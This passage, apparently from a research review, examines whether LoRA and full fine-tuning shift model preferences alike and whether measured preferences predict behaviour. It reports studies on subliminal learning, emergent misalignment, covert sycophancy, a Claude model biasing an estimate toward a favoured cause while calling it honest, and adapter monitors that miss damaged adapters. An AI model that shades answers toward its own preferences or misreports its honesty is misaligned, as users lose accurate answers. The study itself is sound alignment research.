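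Together, these experiments show that subliminal learning doesn't require an adapter, but that full fine-tuning needs much more data than an adapter does to produce it from a prompted teacher. The size of this gap is less certain in ordinary practice, because Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer, whereas a developer would usually choose the one with the lowest held-out loss. At the lowest-loss learning rate, transfer still fell as rank increased for cats and dolphins, but it was low at every rank for owls and dogs. These comparisons also used only one seed.

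The gap between adapters and full fine-tuning was more robust when the teacher answered ordinary instructions. In one version, the teacher favoured Catholicism and a filter removed answers that mentioned it. Gemma 3 4B students named Catholicism in 54% of test answers at rank 8, 26% at rank 256 and 14% after full fine-tuning. All the adapters transferred more of the preference than full fine-tuning did, even when the researchers chose learning rates by held-out loss. A researcher who tested only rank 8 would have correctly predicted a shift under full fine-tuning but overestimated the rate almost fourfold.

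Subliminal learning can also transfer skills. *Beyond Owls* (2026) used rank-32 adapters to train a student on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated instructions, and the student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%. In a similar experiment by Feng and colleagues, adapters of ranks 1 to 128 transferred the skill about equally well, but full fine-tuning gave only about half as much improvement.

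### Preferences carried by human feedback

Human ratings might carry hidden preferences in the same way. A Stanford project tested this with PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries rate model answers. The researchers selected conversations in which raters had not been asked to discuss values or controversial topics. They used DPO to train one rank-16 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B for each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico), with about 600 preference pairs per country.

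They then compared the models' answers to international opinion surveys with those of people in each country. All four models were closer to American and British opinion (similarity of about 0.74) than to Chilean and Mexican opinion (0.70–0.72). None showed a reliable advantage for its own country.

The researchers measured that advantage by subtracting a model's average similarity to the other three countries from its similarity to its own. The estimates were +0.022 for the American model, +0.021 for the British, −0.033 for the Chilean and −0.016 for the Mexican. But a model that scored 0.74 for the United States and Britain and 0.71 for Chile and Mexico would get +0.02 for either of the first two countries and −0.02 for either of the others, regardless of who rated its training data. Comparing different models on the same country's opinions avoids this problem. The British model matched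 Chilean opinion slightly better than the Chilean model did.

There was little evidence of a difference in style either. A classifier correctly distinguished answers from American-trained and British-trained models 52.7% of the time. Its accuracy varied by about 10 points between test sets, so this result is compatible with guessing.

These results don't rule out transfer. Feng and colleagues selected roughly 14,000 to 37,000 pairs from existing datasets for their link to owls, while the Stanford study used a small number of unselected pairs. It also used only adapters, so it can't show what full fine-tuning would do.

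### Equal performance and different weights

LoRA usually performs about as well as full fine-tuning on the training task. Schulman compared full fine-tuning with LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512, measuring the loss on text. LoRA did worse when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity, when only the attention layers had adapters and, in some cases, when batches were large. In reinforcement learning, LoRA matched full fine-tuning even at small ranks.

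*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on nine Qwen and Llama models and four commercial datasets, training on 5,000 examples for one epoch. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower validation loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The best learning rate was typically about 33 times higher for LoRA, so a study that uses one rate for both methods would put at least one at a disadvantage.

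Two fine-tuning methods can reach similar training loss and still differ in their side effects. Feng and colleagues tested this with a teacher model that answered in French when a question contained a woman's name. They trained students to match the teacher's probabilities on number sequences. Fully fine-tuned students matched those probabilities as well as the LoRA students did, but never acquired the habit of answering in French. The habit transferred best at LoRA ranks 3 to 8.

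The two methods also change the weights differently. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) broke weight matrices down into singular vectors, the separate directions along which a matrix acts, each with its own strength. LoRA added strong new directions, which they call intruder dimensions, while full fine-tuning did not. Scaling these directions down made the model better at predicting text like its original training data, with little loss on the new task.

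LoRA models nevertheless forgot less overall than fully fine-tuned ones, so the different structure doesn't show that LoRA disrupts a model more. It does mean that similar scores can come from quite different changes. If a measured preference depends on intruder dimensions, full fine-tuning might not reproduce it.

### Whether low rank changes the whole personality

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, proposed that adapters might cause emergent misalignment. On this view, a low-capacity adapter can't easily learn the details of writing insecure code, so it strengthens a malicious persona the model already has. Adapters of very low rank would learn too little to have any effect, those of intermediate rank would change the persona, and those of high rank could learn the task itself.

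Cundy, who works at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, repeated the insecure-code experiment on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at 18 LoRA ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each. Loss on held-out code kept falling as the rank increased, while misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50. This fits the hypothesis, but misalignment was rare (around 2%) and came mostly from answers to two questions. Some misalignment also remained at high ranks, where the hypothesis predicts little.

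Other features of the experiment could have produced the peak. Because of memory limits, Cundy rounded the base model's weights to 4 bits for ranks above 192, so those runs differ in precision as well as rank. Models with lower loss more often answered in code, and the coherence filter tended to remove those answers. Cundy doesn't describe tuning the learning rate for each rank, and using one learning rate for all ranks produced a similar peak in subliminal learning. He ran no full fine-tuning, because it needed too much memory.

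Some of the later evidence supports a weaker version of the idea, that low rank may make a broad change more likely. Feng and colleagues found that constraints favoured a broad preference over memorising the data. Soligo and colleagues found that general misalignment was a more efficient solution than narrow bad advice, which would matter most when capacity is scarce. However, models with rank-1 adapters trained on bad advice became clearly misaligned, contrary to the prediction that very low ranks should have little effect. In Mukherjee and colleagues' study, unsafe advice also spread beyond its subject under full-parameter training, so a broad change doesn't require low rank.

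### Which stage of training sets a model's values

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained all the parameters of two Llama 3 and two Qwen3 models and tracked the models' values through post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and sampled five answers to each. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

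Supervised fine-tuning on two datasets not meant to teach political views quickly changed the models' stances, and how they changed depended on the dataset. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a dataset of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. The share of neutral answers came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca, a dataset of synthetic instructions, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

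The researchers then applied three preference-training algorithms: DPO, PPO (a reinforcement-learning method that uses a separate reward model) and SimPO, which drops DPO's reference model and requires the better answer to score higher by a set margin. On two standard datasets, none of them changed the models' values much. The researchers attribute this to the data, since the better and worse answers in a pair usually took similar stances. Training on such a pair does little to favor one stance over the other. When the answers in synthetic pairs differed clearly in their values, preference training could change the models' values, and the outcome depended on the algorithm.

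DPO had a larger effect on Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an open model available at every training stage. A separate group of researchers profiled it after each stage using 43,960 questions, each involving a choice between two of 265 values. A judge model scored how strongly each answer favoured either value, and the researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to these scores to rank the values. The ranking changed most during DPO and the supervised stage that taught the model to follow instructions, less during an earlier supervised stage on reasoning, and least during the final reinforcement learning, which rewarded only answers that a program could check.

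Supervised training raised safety-related values, such as responsiveness to trauma, and DPO lowered them again. Much of this may reflect how often the model refused, because refusals were the highest-scoring answers for some values. On a second test designed to avoid refusals, changes in values were still related to refusal across the models the group examined, though less strongly.

These results are compatible with Bhatia and colleagues' explanation. If the better answers in Olmo's DPO data complied with requests more often than the worse ones, the answers within the pairs would have differed clearly in values. The measures also differ, since a value can move in a ranking of 265 values without the model changing its stance on immigration.

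### Adapter studies as models of real training

An adapter study usually trains an assistant that has already been through all of these stages, and measures it immediately afterwards. This resembles a customer fine-tuning a finished model. The results are weaker evidence of what the same data would do in the middle of a developer's pipeline, where later training might reverse the shift, as DPO did with Olmo's safety-related values. Bhatia and colleagues' models started without assistant training, so their early stances may also have been easier to change than those of a finished assistant.

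Examples in real training data also shift preferences in different directions. When the Olmo researchers fine-tuned the model on only the safer half of WildChat, its safety-related values rose more than when they used the whole dataset, despite fewer examples. Datasets in adapter studies are often designed to shift preferences in one direction, like the "likes" stories about spreadsheets, so their effects may be larger than those of the same examples in a mixed dataset.

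The best way to test whether an adapter result holds for full fine-tuning is to repeat the neutral and trait arms with full fine-tuning, tuning the learning rate for each method on held-out loss. Running the comparison at two dataset sizes would show whether a missing shift appears with more data. Full fine-tuning changes the model's original weights and leaves no adapter to turn off, so the researchers would need to keep a copy of those weights for the "before" measurements.

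If full fine-tuning is too expensive, varying the adapter's rank gives some indication of whether a shift would also appear there. In three of Feng and colleagues' experiments (500,000 number sequences, steered teachers and letter counting), transfer was about the same across ranks, and full fine-tuning produced at least part of it. With 10,000 sequences from a prompted teacher, transfer fell sharply as rank increased, and full fine-tuning produced almost none. A shift that persists at high ranks is therefore more likely to appear under full fine-tuning, though it may be smaller.

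## Whether chosen preferences show up in what a model does

In a typical forced-choice test, the model's answer has no consequences. It can pick the spreadsheet task every time without ever filling in a spreadsheet. In ordinary use, it gets one request at a time and has no alternative to pick.

"Preference" can refer to three kinds of evidence. A stated choice is the model's answer when asked which option it prefers, with no consequences attached. In a performed choice, the model picks a task and then has to do it. Conduct is what the model does when it isn't offered a choice, including how well it works, what it advises and whether it refuses. An adapter could shift one of these without changing the others.

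### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues built their study around choices that the models then acted on. In the test with 900 pairs of questions, each of the 20 models used the first line of its reply to name the question it preferred, then answered that question. A second test used GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work assignments. The researchers made 720 pairs from 20 assignments in each of nine industry sectors and told the models to begin work on the assignment they chose from each pair.

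The models' rankings of question categories were more alike than their rankings of work sectors. For a typical pair of models, the correlation was about 0.79 across the ten question categories and 0.5 to 0.6 across the nine sectors, where some pairs' rankings hardly agreed. Technical and scientific services generally ranked highest and real estate lowest. With only nine sectors, two models could easily show a correlation of that size by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the typical value across all 190 pairs.

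Nearly every model liked the "leisure" questions best. This seems to link the models' choices to what they do freely, since the researchers based these questions on the models' own free essays. However, the models may partly have been choosing model-written text, because a language model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others. What models do freely also depends on the setting. Of 400 free essays, 84% were contemplative, and memory and attention were common themes. Given a terminal and web access, the same models pursued different activities. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 drew mathematical patterns, while GPT 5.4 read astronomy news.

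### Whether doing the task reveals a preference

Wang and colleagues call these choices "revealed" preferences, a term from economics. Experimental economists often make participants accept the outcome of their choices, so that a false answer leaves them worse off. The researchers argue that having to do the chosen task has the same effect on a model. That would require the model to anticipate the work when it chooses, and the work to matter to it. A model that doesn't reason first writes the letter of its chosen option before doing any of the work, as it would in a stated choice. All three of the study's choice experiments required the model to do the chosen task, so there are no stated choices on the same pairs for comparison.

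To save money, the researchers also cut off each reply to the work assignments at 300 tokens, far short of a finished piece of work. They point out that the models didn't know about the cut-off, so it couldn't have influenced the choice. That is right, but the work itself couldn't have influenced the choice either, because it came afterwards. Only the expectations the model formed from the prompt could. The prompt mentioned reference files that "would be provided at the time of completion", so a model could have expected the real assignment to come later.

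A third experiment gives better evidence that the described work affects the choice. The models chose between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. When tedious and creative tasks were matched for output length, the models usually picked the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as converting temperatures or sorting words, than for creative ones, such as writing metaphors. A general dislike of long answers would not produce that difference. A stated choice might still show the same pattern, because a model could have learned from human writing that people avoid tedious work.

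A performed choice is probably best treated as a stated choice with useful extra data on how well the model did the task. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues use "revealed" in a different sense. They ask a model for its probabilities and its decision in an uncertain situation, then calculate which costs would best explain the decision. They never ask the model what it prefers, but they still need to give it a choice.

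Wang and colleagues found that a question scored about 310 Elo points lower if an honest answer was likely to be unwelcome, enough for a model to choose an otherwise similar question about 86% of the time. They call this covert sycophancy. But users don't usually give a model a choice of questions, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model is less honest when someone asks it if their novel is any good.

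### Advice, refusals and test scores

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested directly whether models' preferences affect their behaviour in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* They studied five unnamed frontier models and 72 possible donation recipients. They compared every pair of recipients to get Elo scores, then observed the models in separate conversations.

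All five models gave advice that matched their preferences. When a user had won $1,000 and asked which of two recipients to give it to, the scores from the advice correlated with the preference scores at 0.94 to 0.98. But the two questions were almost the same. To measure preference, the researchers had asked which recipient "has the most positive impact on the world", and a model that answers consistently will recommend that recipient to a donor. The advice matched the preference scores at least as closely as the models' own direct rankings did (0.91 to 0.92). The result shows that the models rate merit consistently across conversations, but not that a model's own liking for a recipient influences its advice.

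Refusals are stronger evidence because the models weren't asked to refuse. The researchers repeated each donation question until the model gave a usable answer, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts when they ranked the recipients low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83. Controversy might explain part of this, since models could both rank divisive recipients low and be trained to be cautious about them.

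The effect almost disappeared when the model had a task to do. In one test, a user asked for help with a yes-or-no reading question from the BoolQ benchmark and promised to donate the prize money to a named recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient. A third tended to be less accurate, but the difference was significant on only one of the two sets of questions. The other two showed no relationship. For the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

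Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks in which the model used tools, but these tests could only have detected a large one. On the cybersecurity tasks, each model made 400 attempts for its five favourite recipients and 400 for its five least favourite. At a success rate near 50%, a simple comparison of two groups that size has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so it would have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ.

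### Preferred outcomes as incentives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether preferences affect effort, using more varied tasks. The researchers first fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models in each of four domains. Three domains concerned saving lives, grouped by religion, nationality or animal species, and the fourth covered political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices well and, as one would expect, almost always ranked saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

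The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three judge models compared the two entries without seeing the promised outcome. There were 8,400 such comparisons, and the researchers ran similar contests with other changes to the prompt.

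| Entry written with | Compared with | Win rate, ties excluded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a great effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer in the prompt | "Skilled" writer in the prompt | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no detectable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The effort instruction made a clear difference in 25 of them, so the models could write better and the judges could detect the improvement. Neither a larger gap in utility nor letting the models reason before they wrote essays helped. The interval allows a small effect, with a win rate of up to about 54%, but even that would matter little in practice because more than half of the comparisons ended in ties.

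The researchers conclude that preferences measured this way don't act as incentives. However, the models did worse work when the promised outcome was harmful. Developers had probably trained them against harmful causes, so this effect may be a mild form of refusal, unrelated to the rankings. It still shows that a promised outcome can affect the quality of the work in this set-up.

Another limitation is that the experiment tests whether a model works harder at an essay to save pandas, not whether it works better on a category of task it prefers. A model that prefers spreadsheets to emotional support might do spreadsheets better even with no prize, just as someone indifferent to a bonus may still work better at a job they enjoy. The donation experiments have the same limitation because they also varied who would benefit from the work but not the work itself.

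### Preferences in estimates and random picks

Other behaviour does seem to follow preferences. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models gave different estimates depending on which side helped the good cause. In one run, where the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million, Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its figure repeatedly until it reached 36 million. In its summarised reasoning, the model described its estimates as honest throughout.

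In another test, which is closer to a category profile, the researchers asked models how much they liked various leisure activities, then separately asked them to pick one of two activities at random for a user who couldn't decide. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activity they had said they liked more, even when they could have used a clock to randomise. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

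These results and the incentives study are compatible if preferences mostly affect answers that leave room for judgement. A model can shift an estimate or a "random" pick without doing the job noticeably worse. It has less room when writing a good essay or answering a reading question, and developers train heavily for both. The money transfers don't fit this explanation well, because the preference seems to have affected the model's persistence there.

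Preferences measured by asking a model may also be poor predictors of its behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to dedicated preference questions with choices in strategic games. Without persona instructions, the models showed more concern for other players and the environment in their answers than in the games, where they favoured their own payoff more. Preferences and decision errors estimated from one game helped predict behaviour in another.

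### The missing before-and-after test

All these studies tested models as their developers released them. They can show that preferences and conduct are correlated, but a third factor, such as a recipient's reputation, could cause both. Researchers can address this problem by using adapters to change the preference and then checking whether conduct changes too.

No published study appears to have repeated these tests with an adapter off and on. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on chosen behaviours, but the adapters learned to output the number of a behaviour, which is a stated choice. Jiang and colleagues came closer, finding that models wrote shorter programs if they had to use their favourite word. But that test concerned a word inserted into a task, and the models had no preference between kinds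 of task.

The spreadsheet stories would be a good starting point, because their "likes" and "dislikes" versions are so closely matched. The experiment would take all four arms, with several seeds for each kind of adapter, and make three measurements on the same tasks:

- **Stated choice:** the model picks between a spreadsheet task and an emotional-support task, and the conversation ends.
- **Performed choice:** the model sees the same pairs, but the prompt requires it to complete the task it picks, with no cut-off.
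- **Conduct:** the model receives each task by itself.

Comparing the first two measurements would show whether having to do the work changes the choice. To measure conduct, a program could check the spreadsheets, and blind judges could compare the supportive replies. The researchers should also record refusals, length, and how often the model retries after an error. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* supports matching each preference closely to the behaviour it is meant to predict. It argues that earlier studies found weak links partly because they used broad personality traits, which predict specific behaviours poorly even in people.

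The most informative result would be the "likes" adapters' advantage over the "dislikes" adapters on spreadsheet tasks, minus their advantage on emotional support. Suppose the "likes" adapters complete 82% of spreadsheet tasks correctly and the "dislikes" adapters 78%. If the "likes" adapters are also 4 points better at emotional support, the difference is zero, and they are better models overall. If they are 4 points worse at it, the difference is 8 points, and quality has moved in the same direction as preference. In that case, adapters that shift choices more should also shift quality more.

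A null result would need a check like the effort instruction, to show that the test can detect better work when it occurs. It would also need enough answers. With accuracy near 80%, a test needs about 1,350 answers per arm to have a 90% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two arms, and about 34,000 per arm for a 1-point difference. Variation between tasks and seeds would raise both numbers.

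An adapter that shifted a model's choices but not its conduct could still matter in practice, because an AI agent makes performed choices whenever it decides which items on a to-do list to handle first.

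## Evidence from activations, weights and self-reports

A category profile can show shifts only in the categories it tests. If training on spreadsheet stories also made a model avoid legal questions, a profile without a legal category would not show it. Researchers have looked for such changes by comparing a model's internal states or weights before and after training, and by training models to report what changed.

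### Activations and steering

As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list often has thousands of numbers, and researchers treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Many concepts correspond to directions in this space. A researcher can find a direction for French, for example, by averaging the activations on French text and subtracting the average on English text.

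A probe is a simple formula, often a weighted sum, that predicts something from the model's activations. It may pick up a feature that the model never uses. Steering adds a direction to the activations, but unlike a probe, it shows whether changing them changes the model's answers.

### Reading the training subject from unrelated text

With a LoRA adapter, it is easy to run the same text with the adapter on and off and subtract one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with their originals. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned from harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was a cat-loving student from the subliminal-learning experiments. The method has four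 steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. Average the difference between the models at each of the five positions.
3. Insert each average into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, and record which words come out.
4. Add the average to the tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated requests.

Although the texts were unrelated to the training, 20–80% of the top 20 words at the most revealing position were relevant to the training. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks.

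The cat-loving model is the most relevant case for preferences. Its training data contained only numbers, yet the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". The method can therefore reveal a preference that is not stated in the training data.

To test whether these clues are useful, the researchers gave them to GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been trained to do. GPT-5 could also put five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified at least the general subject for 91% of the models and scored at least four out of five for detail on 30%. With 50 prompts but no clues, the figures were 39% and 1%.

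A researcher could use this method to choose which categories to profile, but it may not show which way a preference moved. An adapter trained on stories about liking spreadsheets and another trained on stories about disliking them would probably both produce words about spreadsheets. Subtracting one adapter's activations from the other's should cancel the shared subject and might leave the difference in attitude.

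The method doesn't measure the size of a shift in behaviour either. Minder and colleagues rescaled each difference before turning it into words, and steered the model with the largest multiple of the difference that kept the text coherent. A weak and a strong preference could therefore give equally clear results.

### Why mixed training data weaken the trace

If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards cakes whatever the input. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues took the part of the tuned model's activations that lay along the difference and replaced it with the original model's. All three models tested became worse at predicting the training documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary text, so the constant lean was a form of overfitting.

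Mixing ordinary web text into the training data weakened the trace. Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 documents about false facts weakened it clearly. With 40,000 web texts, GPT-5's average score fell to two out of five or lower.

The mixture also made the models learn the false facts less well, so part of the weaker trace may reflect weaker learning. The drop in learning was large for Llama 3.2 1B but much smaller for the Qwen and Gemma models, which shows that a model can learn most of its training material with little trace. Ordinary chat training left almost no trace. Finding no trace is therefore poor evidence that an adapter changed nothing, although a clear trace is good evidence of what it learned.

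### A direction that predicts choices

Other researchers have looked for the internal basis of preferences themselves. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used 6,000 tasks, including coding, mathematics, fiction and harmful requests. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time, asked each model to complete one, and fitted utilities to the choices. They then trained a probe to predict a task's utility from the activations at the end of that task's prompt. The formula is

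predicted utility = w · x + b

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. They call w the preference vector.

On tasks left out of its training, the probe's predictions correlated with the measured utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87 when the probe had seen no tasks on the same topic. A probe on a separate model that only encodes text did worse, so a task's topic doesn't fully explain the predictions.

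The researchers also profiled Gemma's preferences over the 6,000 tasks separately under each of six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and an evil character called Damien Kross. They standardised each persona's utilities before comparing topics. The profiles differed widely. No two correlated above 0.51, and the evil persona's correlated negatively with the ordinary assistant's (−0.15).

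A probe trained only on the assistant's choices still predicted the evil persona's utilities, with a weak correlation of +0.24. Assuming that the persona shared the assistant's preferences would have given a negative correlation. In all 42 pairings of one persona's probe with another persona's activations, the probe predicted better than the assumption that the two personas had the same preferences. The personas therefore seem to share part of the mechanism for valuing tasks, even when they value opposite things.

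Steering could almost completely determine Gemma's choice between two tasks. The researchers added the preference vector to the tokens of the first task and subtracted it from those of the second. The chance of choosing the first task rose from about 1% at the strongest negative setting to 99% at the strongest positive one. A random direction had no effect. Across the six personas, the chance rose on average from about 5% to 95%.

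The same method had no comparable effect in Qwen, so the evidence that the vector causes choices comes from one model. Adding the vector to every token raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%, so it may represent a general willingness to go along with a task as well as preference.

### Using the preference vector before and after training

The main advantage of a probe is speed. Six thousand tasks form about 18 million pairs, but probing them takes only one run per task with the adapter off and one with it on. A researcher could score thousands of varied tasks this way, then use forced choices to check the tasks whose scores changed most. This would not require fixed categories, but it could find only shifts that affect tasks in the pool.

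It is unclear whether a probe trained on the base model still works after fine-tuning. Gilg and colleagues tested one on Llama 3.1 8B with adapters that gave the model different characters, such as sarcastic or poetic. For all 11 characters, the probe predicted the new preferences better than the original model's utilities did. They chose the best of five layers for each character, which may have somewhat inflated the result.

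The probe failed on a Qwen-3.5-122B model fine-tuned to be a sadist. The model's choices had clearly changed, with the harmful task chosen 78% of the time, but the original probe's predictions correlated at only −0.10 with the new utilities. In a before-and-after study, that correlation could make a large shift look like random noise.

A working probe would probably also underestimate the shift. When Gilg and colleagues applied a probe trained on one persona to another persona's activations, its predictions correlated at 0.67 with the first persona's preferences and at 0.43 with the second's. A probe trained on the base model and applied to the tuned model is likely to be biased towards the base model's profile in the same way. Training a new probe on the tuned model's choices would avoid this bias, but it requires the forced-choice measurements that the probe was meant to replace.

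### A common direction for misalignment

Activations may also help explain why narrow training has broad effects. The researchers who built the model organisms of emergent misalignment looked for a direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. They took a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and subtracted its average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Adding this difference to the activations of the model before fine-tuning made up to 50% of its answers misaligned.

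A direction found in a model fine-tuned on harmful medical advice also affected a model fine-tuned on harmful advice about extreme sports. Removing it from the second model's activations reduced misaligned answers from 20.2% to 4.5%. The datasets have little in common besides harmful advice, so training on either seems to strengthen something the original model already represented.

The group then examined a medical model with nine rank-1 adapters, each in a different layer. They recorded how much of its fixed vector B each adapter added while the model processed different kinds of answers, and trained classifiers on these nine numbers. The classifier that separated medical misaligned answers from other misaligned answers relied on two of the adapters, while the one that separated misaligned from aligned answers on other subjects relied on six. Steering with each group of adapters supported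 this split.

The training had therefore taught the model both a general tendency and a medical one. The division between them is rough, however, since the first classifiers were right only 60–69% of the time, and the clear split appeared when the researchers kept only the tokens on which the tuned model differed most from the original.

Researchers need examples of a trait to find such a direction, so the method can't discover a preference that nobody suspects. Comparing directions can also miss a shared effect. The B vector of a single rank-1 adapter was almost at right angles to the misalignment direction in the same layer (a cosine of 0.04, where 1 means the same direction), yet both made the model misaligned. Their effects on later layers were more alike, with a cosine of 0.42. The angle between two adapters' directions is therefore weak evidence of whether they change behaviour by similar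 amounts.

### One vector for every input

A LoRA adapter can respond differently to every input, but Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, found that much of its effect comes from adding the same vector each time. If z is the list of activations entering an adapted matrix and μ is its average over many inputs, the adapter's contribution splits into two parts:

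γBAz = γBAμ + γBA(z − μ)

The first term is the same for every input, and the second varies. Suppose an adapter adds (3, 1) for one input and (3, −1) for another. The shared part is (3, 0), which accounts for 9/10 of the average squared length.

The researchers trained rank-8 adapters on 18 models, using 17 question-answering and classification tasks and nine behaviours, such as replying in a given language. They then reduced each adapter to its shared part, one constant vector per matrix. On average, this preserved 85% of the adapter's improvement on the tasks and 86% on the behaviours. A simpler adapter, trained from the start as one constant vector per layer, matched ordinary LoRA on the tasks (74.6% accuracy against 74.5%).

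This could help explain why trained preferences spread. If training on spreadsheet stories mainly adds the same vector to the model's activations on every input, that vector will also be present when the model chooses between logic puzzles and romance novels. For the preference to stay narrow, the adapter's effect would have to vary with the input. That fits Soligo and colleagues' finding that models learned to be generally misaligned more easily than to give bad medical advice alone.

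Gröger and colleagues do not test this explanation, because they measured performance on new inputs for the trained task or behaviour, not on unrelated subjects. The average μ also depends on the inputs used to compute it, so a vector that is constant over medical questions might be different for poems. Minder and colleagues provide some independent support, because the differences they found appeared on text unrelated to the training.

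A constant vector can have different effects on different inputs, because later layers combine it with whatever else the model is processing. The shared part also isn't always necessary. Removing it left 61% of the improvement on the tasks, and two other removal methods left 75% and 84%. It mattered more for general traits such as a persona or language, where removing it left 33%. Preferences may be more like these traits than like question answering, but nobody appears to have run this test on a category profile. A researcher could reduce the "likes" and "dislikes" spreadsheet adapters to their shared vectors and measure how much of each shift remains, on the trained pair and on the others.

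Low rank doesn't seem to cause this pattern, because full fine-tuning moved the activations for different inputs in nearly as uniform a direction as LoRA did. The shared vector could therefore explain broad transfer under both methods, but it doesn't obviously explain differences between them. Its length also doesn't measure a preference. The shared part made up more of what the updates added when they were trained without the rank limit (95%, against 90% with it), but it preserved less of the improvement on the traits (69% against 87%).

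### What the weights reveal

Researchers can inspect an adapter's weights without running the model. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) is a pre-registered study of how much those weights reveal, using 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Ten came from ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Fourteen were trained by DPO with the preferences reversed, eight to favour harmful answers and six to favour unhelpful ones. Paul built ten more from steering vectors, without training, and the other four came from an earlier pilot.

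For each adapted matrix, Paul broke the product BA into its singular vectors and calculated spectral features describing the overall size of the change, how evenly its strength is spread over the vectors, and how closely their directions match those of an average ordinary adapter. A classifier using these features perfectly separated every pair of the four groups (ordinary, harmful, unhelpful and steering-based). Direction was the most informative feature. In the pilot, size alone wasn't enough to distinguish the harmful adapters from the unhelpful ones.

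These perfect scores come from tests with only two to five adapters per group. The DPO runs also shared a seed and used 200 training examples each, so adapters with the same objective probably saw the same data and differed mainly in how long they trained. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognise two datasets rather than two objectives. Comparisons with the ordinary adapters are also confounded, because those adapters differ in training method as well as in what they learned.

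The features predicted harmful behaviour only coarsely. Adapters trained to favour harmful answers complied with 26.6% of harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for ordinary adapters. The classifier's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with compliance across 24 adapters. But nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so the correlation mostly reflects the difference between ordinary and DPO adapters. The DPO adapters trained to be unhelpful also scored close to 1, although they complied with only 15.3% of harmful requests.

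Within the harmful group, the size of the weight change had a rank correlation of 0.99 with compliance. However, both increased with the length of training, and the correlation was weak in the unhelpful group (0.37). Size may therefore help to rank adapters that share an objective and a training recipe, but it isn't a general measure of behavioural shifts.

The classifier, trained on DPO and ordinary adapters, failed completely on steering-based adapters, rating every one of them as more normal than every DPO adapter. The steering-based adapters also made the model write gibberish, so the failure may not extend to methods that produce a working model. The result still shows that a monitor can pass a badly damaged adapter because it doesn't resemble the known bad ones.

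Such a monitor could flag a suspicious adapter without test questions. It would need a library of adapters with known preferences, trained by the same method, to identify which preference changed.

### Asking the model what changed

An introspection adapter is a second LoRA adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes. Researchers start with many fine-tuned copies of a model, each with a known behaviour, and train one introspection adapter across all of them to answer questions such as how the model's behaviour changed. They then add the adapter to a new fine-tuned model. Because the question is open, the researcher doesn't have to name a category, as they would with a profile.

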